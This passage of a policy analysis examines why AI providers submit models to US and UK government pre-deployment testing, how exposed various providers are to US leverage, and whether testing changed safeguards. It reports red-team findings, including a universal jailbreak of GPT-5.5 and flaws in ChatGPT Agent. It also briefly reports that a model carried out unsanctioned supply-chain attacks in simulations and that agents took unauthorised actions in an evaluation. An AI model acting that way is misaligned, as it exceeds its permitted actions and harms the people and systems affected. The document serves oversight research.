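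*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this exception to a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye, in which a seller may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Some invented numbers show how much this protects weak companies. Suppose test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, half of all providers have no score, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If t is what customers expect of a silent provider, then tested providers scoring below t stay silent. The silent group consists of the untested half, which averages 50, and the tested providers below t, which average t/2. Its overall average must equal t:

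(50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100) = t

Solving for t gives about 41. Customers treat a silent provider as slightly below average, so a provider that scored 5 and hides its score is treated the same as one that was never tested. If every provider had a score and customers knew that, t would fall to zero.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that disclosure costs prevent unravelling only if they are large enough to offset the benefits of disclosing. A few days spent preparing a public summary would probably not excuse a provider's silence, but a ban on publishing classified results would.

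Unravelling can also stop when the audience has only a few choices, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains. A customer deciding whether to buy a model at a fixed price doesn't need an exact score. If the average silent provider is good enough to buy from, a mediocre one can stay silent and still make the sale.

A customer who finds no mention of CAISI in a system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) learns very little about whether the provider took part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting of outside assessments is inconsistent, and that system cards often mention evaluators only in general terms.

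Provider B differs because the government can test its weights after release even if it refuses to take part. Refusing therefore does little harm to its reputation, since customers can wait for the government's study instead of guessing. Both R and F should be smaller for an open-weight provider than they first appear. F should count only the extra harm from officials learning about a fault earlier, or learning more than the public weights would reveal.

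### Testing the assumptions

q0 and q1 are the least certain figures in the inequality. No provider can observe both, because it either takes part or stays out. If A thinks the difference is between two and 12 percentage points, joining could leave it anywhere from 60 worse off to 140 better off. Asking whether the difference exceeds A's five-point break-even is more useful than settling on a precise estimate. Expected values can also understate the threat. A company that could not survive a loss of 2,000 might pay much more than 200 to lower the chance of that loss by ten points.

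The inequality also leaves out conviction. Fleckinger and Glachant describe research in which firms take voluntary action partly to motivate workers and managers or to attract investors who share a cause. An AI company's leaders may believe that governments should know what powerful models can do, and its engineers may prefer to work for a company that agrees. An extra term, M, could represent this on the benefits side. It could be negative if staff objected to giving a model to the NSA. An analyst could explain any decision afterwards by choosing a convenient M, so M belongs in the inequality only if there is separate evidence for it, such as a company continuing to submit models after the government has dropped its threats.

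Free technical help is easier to value because a provider can estimate what a private firm would charge for the same work, though government testers may have knowledge that no private firm could offer. In the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI found two flaws that OpenAI had missed. Such help counts as either a benefit or a reduction in costs, but not both. It is probably worth more to a small company than to one that already does thousands of hours of testing. B would need help worth more than 13 to change its mind.

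Rivals' choices can matter more than either of these. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each earn $100 before any policy. The regulator will tax both unless they cut their combined pollution by a fixed amount. The table shows each firm's profit, with Firm 1 listed first.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
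| **Firm 1 joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 does better by staying out, because it earns 100 instead of 96 and still avoids the tax. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by joining, because it earns 84 instead of 64. In the stable result, one firm makes the whole cut and the other benefits without contributing. When Dawson and Segerson doubled the required cut, a firm that joined alone earned no more than it would under the tax, so it also became stable for both firms to stay out.

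Whether AI companies can free-ride in this way depends on the threat. If they fear a licensing law for the whole industry, Provider A can hope that its competitors' cooperation will satisfy Congress. But their cooperation won't protect A from an export control aimed only at A. The US government's actions in 2026 look more like the targeted export control, so free-riding may be a smaller problem than in Dawson and Segerson's example.

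Competition also affects the cost of delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of launching first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but also that some companies delay to learn from a rival's experience. Suppose most of A's delay cost (D) of 200 comes from a rival launching during the wait, and D would fall to 80 if the rival submitted its model for the same period. A's total costs would then be 130, below its benefits of 150, so it would take part without any threat. Two such companies might both join if each expected the other to, and both refuse otherwise.

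*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that rivals' behaviour matters. People playing a simplified race game based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. AI companies, unlike the participants, have boards and lawyers, so the experiment is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

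### Formal models of AI companies

Several formal models from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this decision. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author reports no formal training in game theory, fits the decision fairly closely. It separates joining a regime from obeying its rules. A developer joins if the value of membership exceeds the cost of compliance plus the expected cost of a mistaken penalty. After joining, it obeys if cheating would increase its expected penalties by more than the amount it would save and gain.

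In the post's example, membership is worth 0.48 and compliance costs 0.20 (in, say, billions of euros), and an honest developer has a 6% chance of being wrongly penalized. Fines below about 1.02 are too small to deter cheating, and fines above about 4.67 drive honest developers away. More accurate detection deters cheating without discouraging anyone from joining. For a testing scheme, this suggests that F should include false alarms and that a careless tester will lose participants. But the post sets the payoff from staying outside at zero, so it leaves out the threat that accounts for most of Provider A's benefits.

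*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies a regulator that can examine a model only from the outside and wants to keep compliant providers in the market and the others out. The paper assumes that a company must pass a test in order to sell. A provider enters testing if its chance of approval exceeds the cost of the test divided by the value of the market. If the test costs 10 and the market is worth 200, a provider with a 5% chance of approval would break even, so the test would attract even providers with poor prospects. Under the US scheme a provider can sell its model without the test, so the value of the market doesn't give it this reason to enter.

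Other models treat joining as a commitment between companies. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), firms pay a fixed cost to join an arrangement that a third party enforces, and an agreement forms only if both accept. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that regulation can make the technology safer and leave two companies in the same development chain better off, so both would pay to have it. But weak regulation can also lead the company that builds the general model to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. Both papers suggest that a provider might value a scheme because it binds other companies, a benefit that a voluntary test with no obligations can hardly offer.

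None of these models covers a situation where the government can't block a release but officials may later penalise companies that refused testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how AI companies respond to evaluations. It lists UK AISI's pre-deployment agreements as one case its software could examine, but does not work through that case.

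## Measuring how much a provider depends on the government that tests it

To estimate a provider's exposure (H in the inequality), an analyst needs to know who pays the provider, where those customers are, and which suppliers, sales channels and investors it would struggle to replace.

Company filings are the best place to start. Listed companies can face penalties for false accounts, and their filings specify what each percentage is a percentage of, which press summaries often omit. For example, overseas on-premise sales made up 11.6% of Z.ai's on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 9.8% of its total revenue, and the first figure is easy to misquote as the overseas share of total revenue.

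### Z.ai

Z.ai sells its models in two ways. With on-premise deployment, it installs a model on the customer's own computers. With its open platform, Z.ai hosts the models, and customers pay by use or by subscription to send requests to them through an application programming interface (API).

Most of Z.ai's revenue moved from on-premise deployment to the platform within a year, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it published under its former name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

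| | First half of 2025 | Full year 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (million yuan) | 191 | 724 | 954 |
| Open platform and API | 15.2% | 26.3% | 86.5% |
| On-premise | 84.8% | 73.7% | 13.5% |

The 954 million yuan is about $142 million. On-premise sales fell by a fifth between the two half-years, while platform sales rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million.

This shift makes Z.ai's exposure to the United States much harder to measure, because the company has broken down only its on-premise revenue by country. In the first half of 2025, 88.4% of that revenue came from mainland China, 11.1% from Malaysia and Singapore, and 0.5% from the United States. The US share of total revenue was therefore between about 0.5%, if no platform customers were American, and about 16%, if all of them were. The same method can't usefully narrow the US share for the first half of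 2026, when the platform brought in 86.5% of revenue and its customers could have been almost anywhere.

The 2025 accounts give no geographical breakdown, on the grounds that revenue came "substantially" from customers in China. They also describe the company's business as providing services "in the PRC", a phrase missing from the equivalent notes for 2026. The change may reflect growth abroad, but it doesn't show how much revenue comes from there.

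The evidence only partly supports the common description of Z.ai's earlier customers as mainly state-owned companies and financial firms. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* draws on the IPO prospectus of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Telecoms companies, which are mostly state-owned in China, supplied 13.6% of on-premise revenue, and other public-sector clients supplied 29.4%. ChinaTalk gives the period as the first nine months of 2025, but its overseas sales figures match Z.ai's six-month figures, so the percentages probably cover the first half of the year.

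Together these clients supplied 43% of on-premise revenue, or about 36% of all revenue. ChinaTalk gives no separate share for financial firms. It names five private clients, none of them financial firms: an office software company, a character-creation platform, a jobs site, a dairy company and an academic database.

Chinese public-sector customers could make Z.ai less willing to take part in US testing. A state-owned telecoms company might object if its supplier gave an unreleased model to the NSA, and that would make R, the commercial revenue from taking part, negative. This pressure has probably weakened. If public-sector clients still bought 43% of on-premise services in the first half of 2026, those purchases would be only about 6% of total revenue, though such clients may also use the platform.

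### MiniMax

MiniMax, a Shanghai company that sells both consumer apps and access to its models, publishes more about where its money comes from. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, with 63.4% from its model-access platform and other enterprise services and the rest from its apps.

Customers outside mainland China supplied 60.8% of MiniMax's half-year revenue, down from 71.8% a year earlier. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives a share of about 73% for the whole of 2025. Overseas revenue still more than tripled between the two half-years, from $21.9 million to $70.8 million. An exposure profile therefore needs amounts of money as well as shares, because the falling share alone could suggest that MiniMax was becoming less dependent on foreign markets.

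The interim results give no separate figure for the United States, but MiniMax's draft prospectus lists US revenue of $10.9 million for the first nine months of 2025, or 20.4% of total revenue. If American customers supplied the same proportion of overseas revenue in the first half of 2026, they paid MiniMax about $20 million, or 17% of the total. This estimate is rough because the mix of customers changed a great deal as the platform grew.

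The 20.4% may also be too low. MiniMax records app revenue by the user's billing address and platform revenue by the country where the customer is incorporated. An American company that buys through a Singapore subsidiary would count as Singaporean. Singapore, with about six million people, supplied 24.3% of MiniMax's revenue, more than the United States did, so some of that money probably came from elsewhere.

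H should measure lost profit rather than lost revenue, because a company that loses customers no longer pays to serve them. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax kept about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs. At that margin, $20 million of US sales over six months would leave about $3.6 million, or roughly $7 million a year. The invented Provider B's H of 100 looks high for a company like MiniMax if US sales are all it could lose.

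The loss might be even smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Z.ai and MiniMax had both raised their API prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited. A provider in that position could sell other customers the capacity that American customers had been using.

### Other foreign providers

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, are private companies and do not publish accounts the way Z.ai and MiniMax do. Press estimates of their sales can show roughly how large they are, but an analyst should treat an unnamed source's figure for the US share of those sales as a guess.

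Alibaba publishes detailed accounts, but its AI models are a small part of its business. Its total revenue was about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. The cloud division, which sells access to its Qwen models alongside ordinary computing services, brought in about 118 billion. Readers cannot work out from either figure how much American customers pay for Qwen. Unlike Z.ai and MiniMax, Alibaba has shares listed in New York, which gives it a clear exposure to the United States.

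Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of some of its models, has close American ties. Its investors include the US chipmaker Nvidia, whose chips it uses, and several American venture capital firms, as well as the Dutch company ASML. Mistral is private, so its dependence on US customers is hard to check, but its suppliers and shareholders give the US government more influence over it than its location in Paris would suggest.

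### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Direct government sales are also a small part of the big US providers' business. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department had spent the full amount in a single year:

- OpenAI's contract would have been about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.
- Anthropic's would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion annualised revenue it announced in February 2026.
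- Google's would have been about 0.05% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which passed $400 billion in 2025.

These percentages cover one contract per company and leave out other public-sector sales. For example, Google and three other companies also share a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly, so older revenue figures make their contracts look more important than they are now.

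The amount a government pays is a poor measure of its value to a provider as a customer. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Those deals add almost nothing to revenue, but both companies presumably expected other benefits, such as larger sales later or the confidence of other cautious customers.

US providers are exposed mainly because they operate under US law. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it put commercial sales at risk as well as government ones. H can therefore be a large part of a US company's total revenue even when government contracts are about 1% of it.

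### Dependence that revenue does not show

A provider's accounts normally record government contractors, such as aerospace companies and consultancies, as commercial customers. If the government tells its contractors to stop using a model, the provider can lose these sales too. For this reason, the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026 threatened more than one contract.

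Suppose a provider has revenue of 1,000, of which 20 comes directly from the government and 300 from its contractors. If the contractors must drop the model entirely, the revenue at risk is 320. If they must drop it only for government work, which makes up a quarter of their use, the revenue at risk is 95. Both figures are far higher than the 20 that comes directly from the government. Providers rarely publish these figures, so an analyst may have to match named customers against public records of federal contracts.

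The US government can restrict a foreign company's access to American chips even if the company has no American customers. In January 2025 the government put Z.ai and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them goods and technology covered by US export rules. Z.ai told investors that it did not rely on such items and expected no material harm.

Its later results are consistent with that, at least for inference (running a finished model for customers). Z.ai reported using more than 100,000 Chinese chips for inference, at a cost comparable to that of imported chips. These figures do not cover training, which needs large amounts of computing power and may still depend on foreign hardware. Z.ai also relies on outside suppliers of computing power. ChinaTalk found that all the cloud suppliers Z.ai disclosed were Chinese, but these suppliers may own American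 chips.

MiniMax has rented most of its computing power. ChinaTalk identified five Chinese cloud suppliers, two based in Singapore and one incorporated in both countries. Renting abroad can let a Chinese company use chips it could not import, though a US rule of November 2026 addresses remote computing. MiniMax may also be starting to buy its own equipment, since the value of its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the first half of 2026.

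A provider can depend on American cloud hosts and app stores to reach customers in other countries. MiniMax paid $2.4 million in commission to outside distribution channels in the first nine months of 2025. If all of it went to app stores at their typical rates of 15% to 30%, the stores handled about $8 million to $16 million of sales, or 15% to 29% of MiniMax's revenue. Some of the stores may be Chinese, but Apple and Google run the main ones outside China. Losing access to Apple's and Google's stores could cost MiniMax sales in Mexico or the Philippines as well as in the United States.

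MiniMax earned another $11.2 million, or 20.9% of revenue, from advertising in its Talkie and Xingye companion apps, some of it through an outside advertising platform. If that platform is American, the US government could affect that part of MiniMax's revenue too.

**Investors and stock listings.** Companies that lose money depend on investors at least as much as on customers. Z.ai's adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was about twice its revenue. In July it sold new shares for about 27 billion yuan, more than 28 times its revenue for the half-year. MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion (roughly $2 billion) that month from shares and convertible bonds, nearly 18 times its half-year revenue.

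A US measure that frightened investors could do more damage than the loss of every American customer. At the price of its July share sale, MiniMax was worth about $10.8 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would have cost its shareholders about $108 million, close to the company's entire revenue for the half-year.

It is less clear how much of this money the US government could influence. Both companies' shares trade in Hong Kong, and being on the Entity List did not stop Z.ai from raising money there. Z.ai's backers in China include Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and, as DIGITIMES reported, several state-backed funds. MiniMax's investors include the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Z.ai plans to raise a further 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, and MiniMax is exploring a listing there too. A Shanghai listing would make either company less dependent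 on foreign investors and probably reduce its exposure to US financial measures.

### Why open-weight models reach further than their revenue

When a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, another company can host the model, charge customers for it and pay the developer nothing. A US business could use such a model every day through an American cloud company without appearing in the developer's accounts. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If Airbnb ran the model itself or through another company's servers, Alibaba may have earned nothing from it.

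Z.ai accepts unpaid use of its models because it expects other benefits. It told investors that the models need wide distribution to get feedback from real tasks, and that publishing them provides it. Some people who try a free model may also later pay for Z.ai's own service, which is usually easier than running the model themselves.

A government assessing its leverage over a developer should measure the developer's revenue in its market separately from how widely the model is used there. Wide use of a Chinese model in the United States may give officials more reason to test it, but they can't threaten to take away income the developer never earned from that use. If they stopped American cloud companies from hosting the model, those companies and their customers would bear much of the immediate cost. The developer would lose feedback and some future sales, which could matter a good deal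 but are hard to estimate.

Several measures give some idea of how much US companies use Chinese models, and each has serious limits.

- **Revenue.** MiniMax's $10.9 million from US customers in nine months of 2025 is a reliable minimum, but it includes consumers and leaves out anyone who used its published weights through another host.
- **Share of traffic.** OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. A study that it published with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025 found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. These figures are now a year old. They cover users worldwide, including hobbyists, and miss large companies that buy directly from providers.
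- **Traffic for one model.** In August 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and a similar service, OpenCode, under the name Ox-Alpha. Z.ai reported that it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days and became the most-used model on both. But Z.ai did not reveal that it had made the model, so the result shows little about whether American companies would knowingly choose a Chinese one. A few automated agents can also use as many tokens as thousands of people.
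- **Downloads.** By late 2025, developers had downloaded Z.ai's open models more than 45 million times. One company may download the same model repeatedly, and a single download can serve a million users. The total also gives no indication of where the users are.

None of these measures gives the share of US companies that use a Chinese model. A survey could, but the employees who answer it may not know which model is inside the software their company buys.

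### Exposure by channel

The table covers only exposure to the US government. "None known" means there is no public sign of such sales, and "unknown" means the available figures are not enough to fill in the cell.

| Provider | US government sales | US commercial sales | Chips and computing | Cloud hosts and app stores | Investors and listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Defense contract of up to $200 million, about 1.5% of 2025 revenue | Large; *exact share unknown* | Mostly US-designed chips | US clouds and app stores | Microsoft is a major shareholder |
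| **Anthropic** | Defense contract of up to $200 million awarded in 2025; *current sales unknown* | Large; *exact share unknown* | US-designed chips | US clouds and app stores | Amazon and Google are investors |
| **Google** | Defense AI contract of up to $200 million, about 0.05% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, plus cloud contracts | About half of Alphabet's revenue | Largely its own chips | Its own cloud and app store | US listing |
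| **Mistral** | *Unknown* | *Unknown* | Nvidia chips | *Unknown* | Nvidia, ASML and US venture capital firms |
| **Z.ai** | None known | 0.5% of on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025; *platform share unknown* | Over 100,000 Chinese chips for inference; *training chips unknown* | *Unknown* | Hong Kong listing; Chinese state funds and technology companies |
| **MiniMax** | None known | 20.4% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025; *2026 share unknown* | Mostly rented from Chinese and Singaporean suppliers; *chip types unknown* | App stores may handle 15% to 29% of revenue | Hong Kong listing; Tencent, Alibaba and Abu Dhabi |
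| **Moonshot AI** | None known | *Unknown* | *Unknown* | *Unknown* | Alibaba is an investor; *US share unknown* |
| **DeepSeek** | None known | *Unknown* | *Current mix unknown* | *Unknown* | *Unknown* |
| **Alibaba** | None known | *Unknown for AI models* | Its own cloud; *chip mix unknown* | Its own cloud; *use of US hosts unknown* | New York and Hong Kong listings |

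## Checking whether testing changed what domestic providers do

US providers could lose a lot by antagonizing their own government, so it is unsurprising that the large ones submit models for testing. It is harder to show that the tests changed what these providers do. An assessor has to identify a fault that government testers found, a later change by the provider, and a reason to think the provider would not have made the change anyway, or not as soon.

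Suppose testers report a jailbreak on 3 March and the provider fixes it on 10 March. If a customer would have reported it in April, the test brought the fix forward by about a month, which is a modest effect. If the provider's engineers had already scheduled the fix for 10 March, the test had no effect. The dates are the same in both cases, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether the test had an effect.

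The public evidence varies a good deal in strength. From weakest to strongest, it can be:

1. A general statement that a provider works with testers, like the one on Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments. It establishes participation and nothing more.
2. A specific finding, with no account of what the provider did about it.
3. A finding and a change, without dates.
4. A dated finding and a dated fix, on the provider's word.
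5. A dated finding and a fix that the testers confirmed by trying the attack again.

An assessor needs some record from before the test to find out what the provider already knew or planned, because even a confirmed fix does not show this.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts from 2025

By OpenAI's own account, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. There is some reason to think the fix would have come later without CAISI's testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, and they found a way past those protections only after more work. If specialists nearly dismissed the flaws, OpenAI's staff could easily have done the same.

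OpenAI's work with UK AISI is harder to judge. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its usage policies or retraining its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to no change or how long each fix took.

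OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Attacks that worked against the whole system then required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings that would probably have got a real attacker banned. The testers had been learning about the system all summer, which should have made their attacks easier, so the added difficulty suggests a real improvement. But OpenAI's other testing campaigns covered the same safeguards, and people outside OpenAI can't tell how much of the improvement came from those campaigns.

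Anthropic's account covers its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get round a model's protections. The institutes found weaknesses in them before and after Anthropic launched the models concerned, and Anthropic patched some of these. One discovery led it to restructure its safeguards against a whole class of attack instead of patching the single example. It was still using another recent finding to improve its defences when it published the account in September 2025. Anthropic gives no dates for the findings or the repairs, so readers can't work out how long the weaker versions were in use.

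Anthropic had given the testers its list of documented vulnerabilities so they could focus on more valuable targets. They had little reason to report anything already on the list, so their findings were probably new to the company. The restructuring is the most convincing example of a change caused by testing, because a company is more likely to have already planned a patch than a rebuild. Outsiders might still have found the simpler weaknesses, since Anthropic also pays members of the public who report faults.

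Both institutes endorsed these accounts but added little evidence of their own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI confirms that it had in-depth access and also refers readers to those posts. The evidence in all four pages therefore comes mainly from the two companies. The institutes' endorsements add some support, because they could have objected if the accounts were wrong, but they also had an interest in the work being seen as a success.

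### Findings from 2026

OpenAI and UK AISI both describe a serious failure of GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder reported the same sequence of events from UK AISI's side.

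The evidence for this finding is stronger than anything in the 2025 accounts, but the evidence for the fix is weaker. OpenAI's card also reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. That result doesn't establish that the launch version blocked UK AISI's jailbreak, because the card describes those campaigns separately from the institute's test and doesn't report a rerun of the institute's attack. OpenAI still released the model, which it was entitled to do.

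Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards, and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). The summary concludes from internal and external tests combined that breaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but it does not link any change to a government finding.

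Providers also change safeguards for reasons other than government testing. Two days after publishing the same card, Anthropic revised it to describe new behaviour in a safeguard that limits the use of Fable 5 to develop rival models. The card's list of revisions doesn't connect this change with government testing. If Anthropic had made the change two days after a CAISI report, readers might have credited CAISI because of the timing alone.

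Some findings have no public response. UK AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model was already on sale, and the institute's list of publications to late October does not show whether OpenAI changed anything. According to the list, the institute tightened the security of its own evaluations after AI agents took unauthorised actions in one of them.

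It is also getting harder to show that a company would have missed a fault without government testing. OpenAI, which first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the US government's request, ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and planned to continue automated testing after launch. A search that large will probably find many of the faults a government tester would have reported, but it may miss attacks that rely on secret knowledge or combine flaws in unusual ways.

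### Launches without a government test

According to the Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without UK testing, the first time this had happened with a major model. The company did give comparable US organisations access, and it has not publicly explained why it skipped the UK tests. Only approved partners could use the model, so the immediate risk was smaller than with a general release. But as Ticong pointed out, UK AISI lost its chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

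Three more models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Neither company confirmed the request. By 11 October the administration had reversed it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which drew on the Telegraph.

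US testing may not fully replace the British tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The public does not know what US testers found in any of these four models or whether the companies acted on it.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Companies also promise to report on their testing, and a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about such a promise. In May 2024, Google and Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers agreed, among other things, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. The card did not name any government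 tester.

Google said the March version was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitment, since anyone could already use the model. Both positions depend on what counts as a release. The dispute shows that Google reported late, but little about whether it had tested the model properly or changed it as a result.

The most detailed study of such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights, and Apple joined in 2024. The study divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by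 the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

| Company | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 |
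| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 |
| Palantir | 47% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Scale AI | 40% | September 2023 |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The average is 53%. The paper gives inconsistent scores for Palantir and Scale AI. Both have 37% in the text but higher scores in the table, and only the table's scores reproduce the paper's averages. The average for securing model weights is low, at 17% if Palantir gets no marks or 23% if it gets full marks.

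Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they did so by signing agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test their models. The indicator therefore measures whether a company agreed to testing, so a company could earn the point and still ignore everything the testers told it.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish anything beyond what the public reporting commitment required, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. A company can also gain points by publicly describing something it was doing long before 2023.

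Some points took no effort to earn. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies that don't make models that generate sound or images generally got these points automatically. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's score, as much as Apple's entire score. All 16 companies also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by CAISI's predecessor.

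A score also goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting, based on evidence up to December 2024, and the Gemini dispute began three months later.

Two newer scorecards cover more recent conduct, but they also aren't designed to isolate what government testing changed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its AI Safety Index, the highest grade it awarded. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, the average company scored about 41 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also revised the criteria.

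### Careful companies may be the ones that volunteer

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' study, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups then had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored far higher than other companies. The forum's six members are the first seven signers without Inflection, so this is largely the same pattern.

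A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of selection can mislead. Suppose six of ten providers are careful and repair 80% of serious faults before launch, while the other four are careless and repair 40%. Testing has no effect on any of them. If five careful providers and one careless one volunteer, the volunteers repair 73% of faults on average and the others repair 50%. Comparing the two groups would make testing appear to raise the repair rate by 23 percentage points.

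Selection can also make testing look worse than it is. Governments mostly want to test the strongest models, which have more dangerous abilities that need safeguards. If those models also have more serious faults, companies that take part will have worse records than those that do not, even if testing helps them.

Selective publication adds another bias. Companies have more reason to publicize a fault they repaired quickly than a warning they ignored. UK AISI needs companies' consent for early access, which gives it a reason to be tactful, although it did publish the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. CAISI has published very little on recent US models. On NIST's news page, the five latest assessments of named models are all of Chinese models, while the latest pre-deployment evaluation of an American model dates from December 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public successes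 could be typical or only the best few.

### Data that would separate selection from effect

The most useful record would be one the provider makes before testing starts. The provider could give an auditor a sealed list of the faults it knows about, the safeguards it plans to use and its planned launch date. After the launch, the auditor would compare the list with the testers' report and with what the provider released. This would not require publishing details of an attack. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar but looser check, a public report six months after a commitment, to help show whether the commitment changed what companies did.

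Comparing the two lists of faults would also give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose the company found 40 faults, the government testers found 12, and nine appear on both lists. The testers added three that the company had missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same method gives a total of

40 × 12 / 9 ≈ 53 faults.

The two teams found 43 different faults between them, so about ten would remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both tend to find the easy faults first, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the company tells the testers which faults it already knows about, as Anthropic did, they will avoid those faults and the estimate will be too high.

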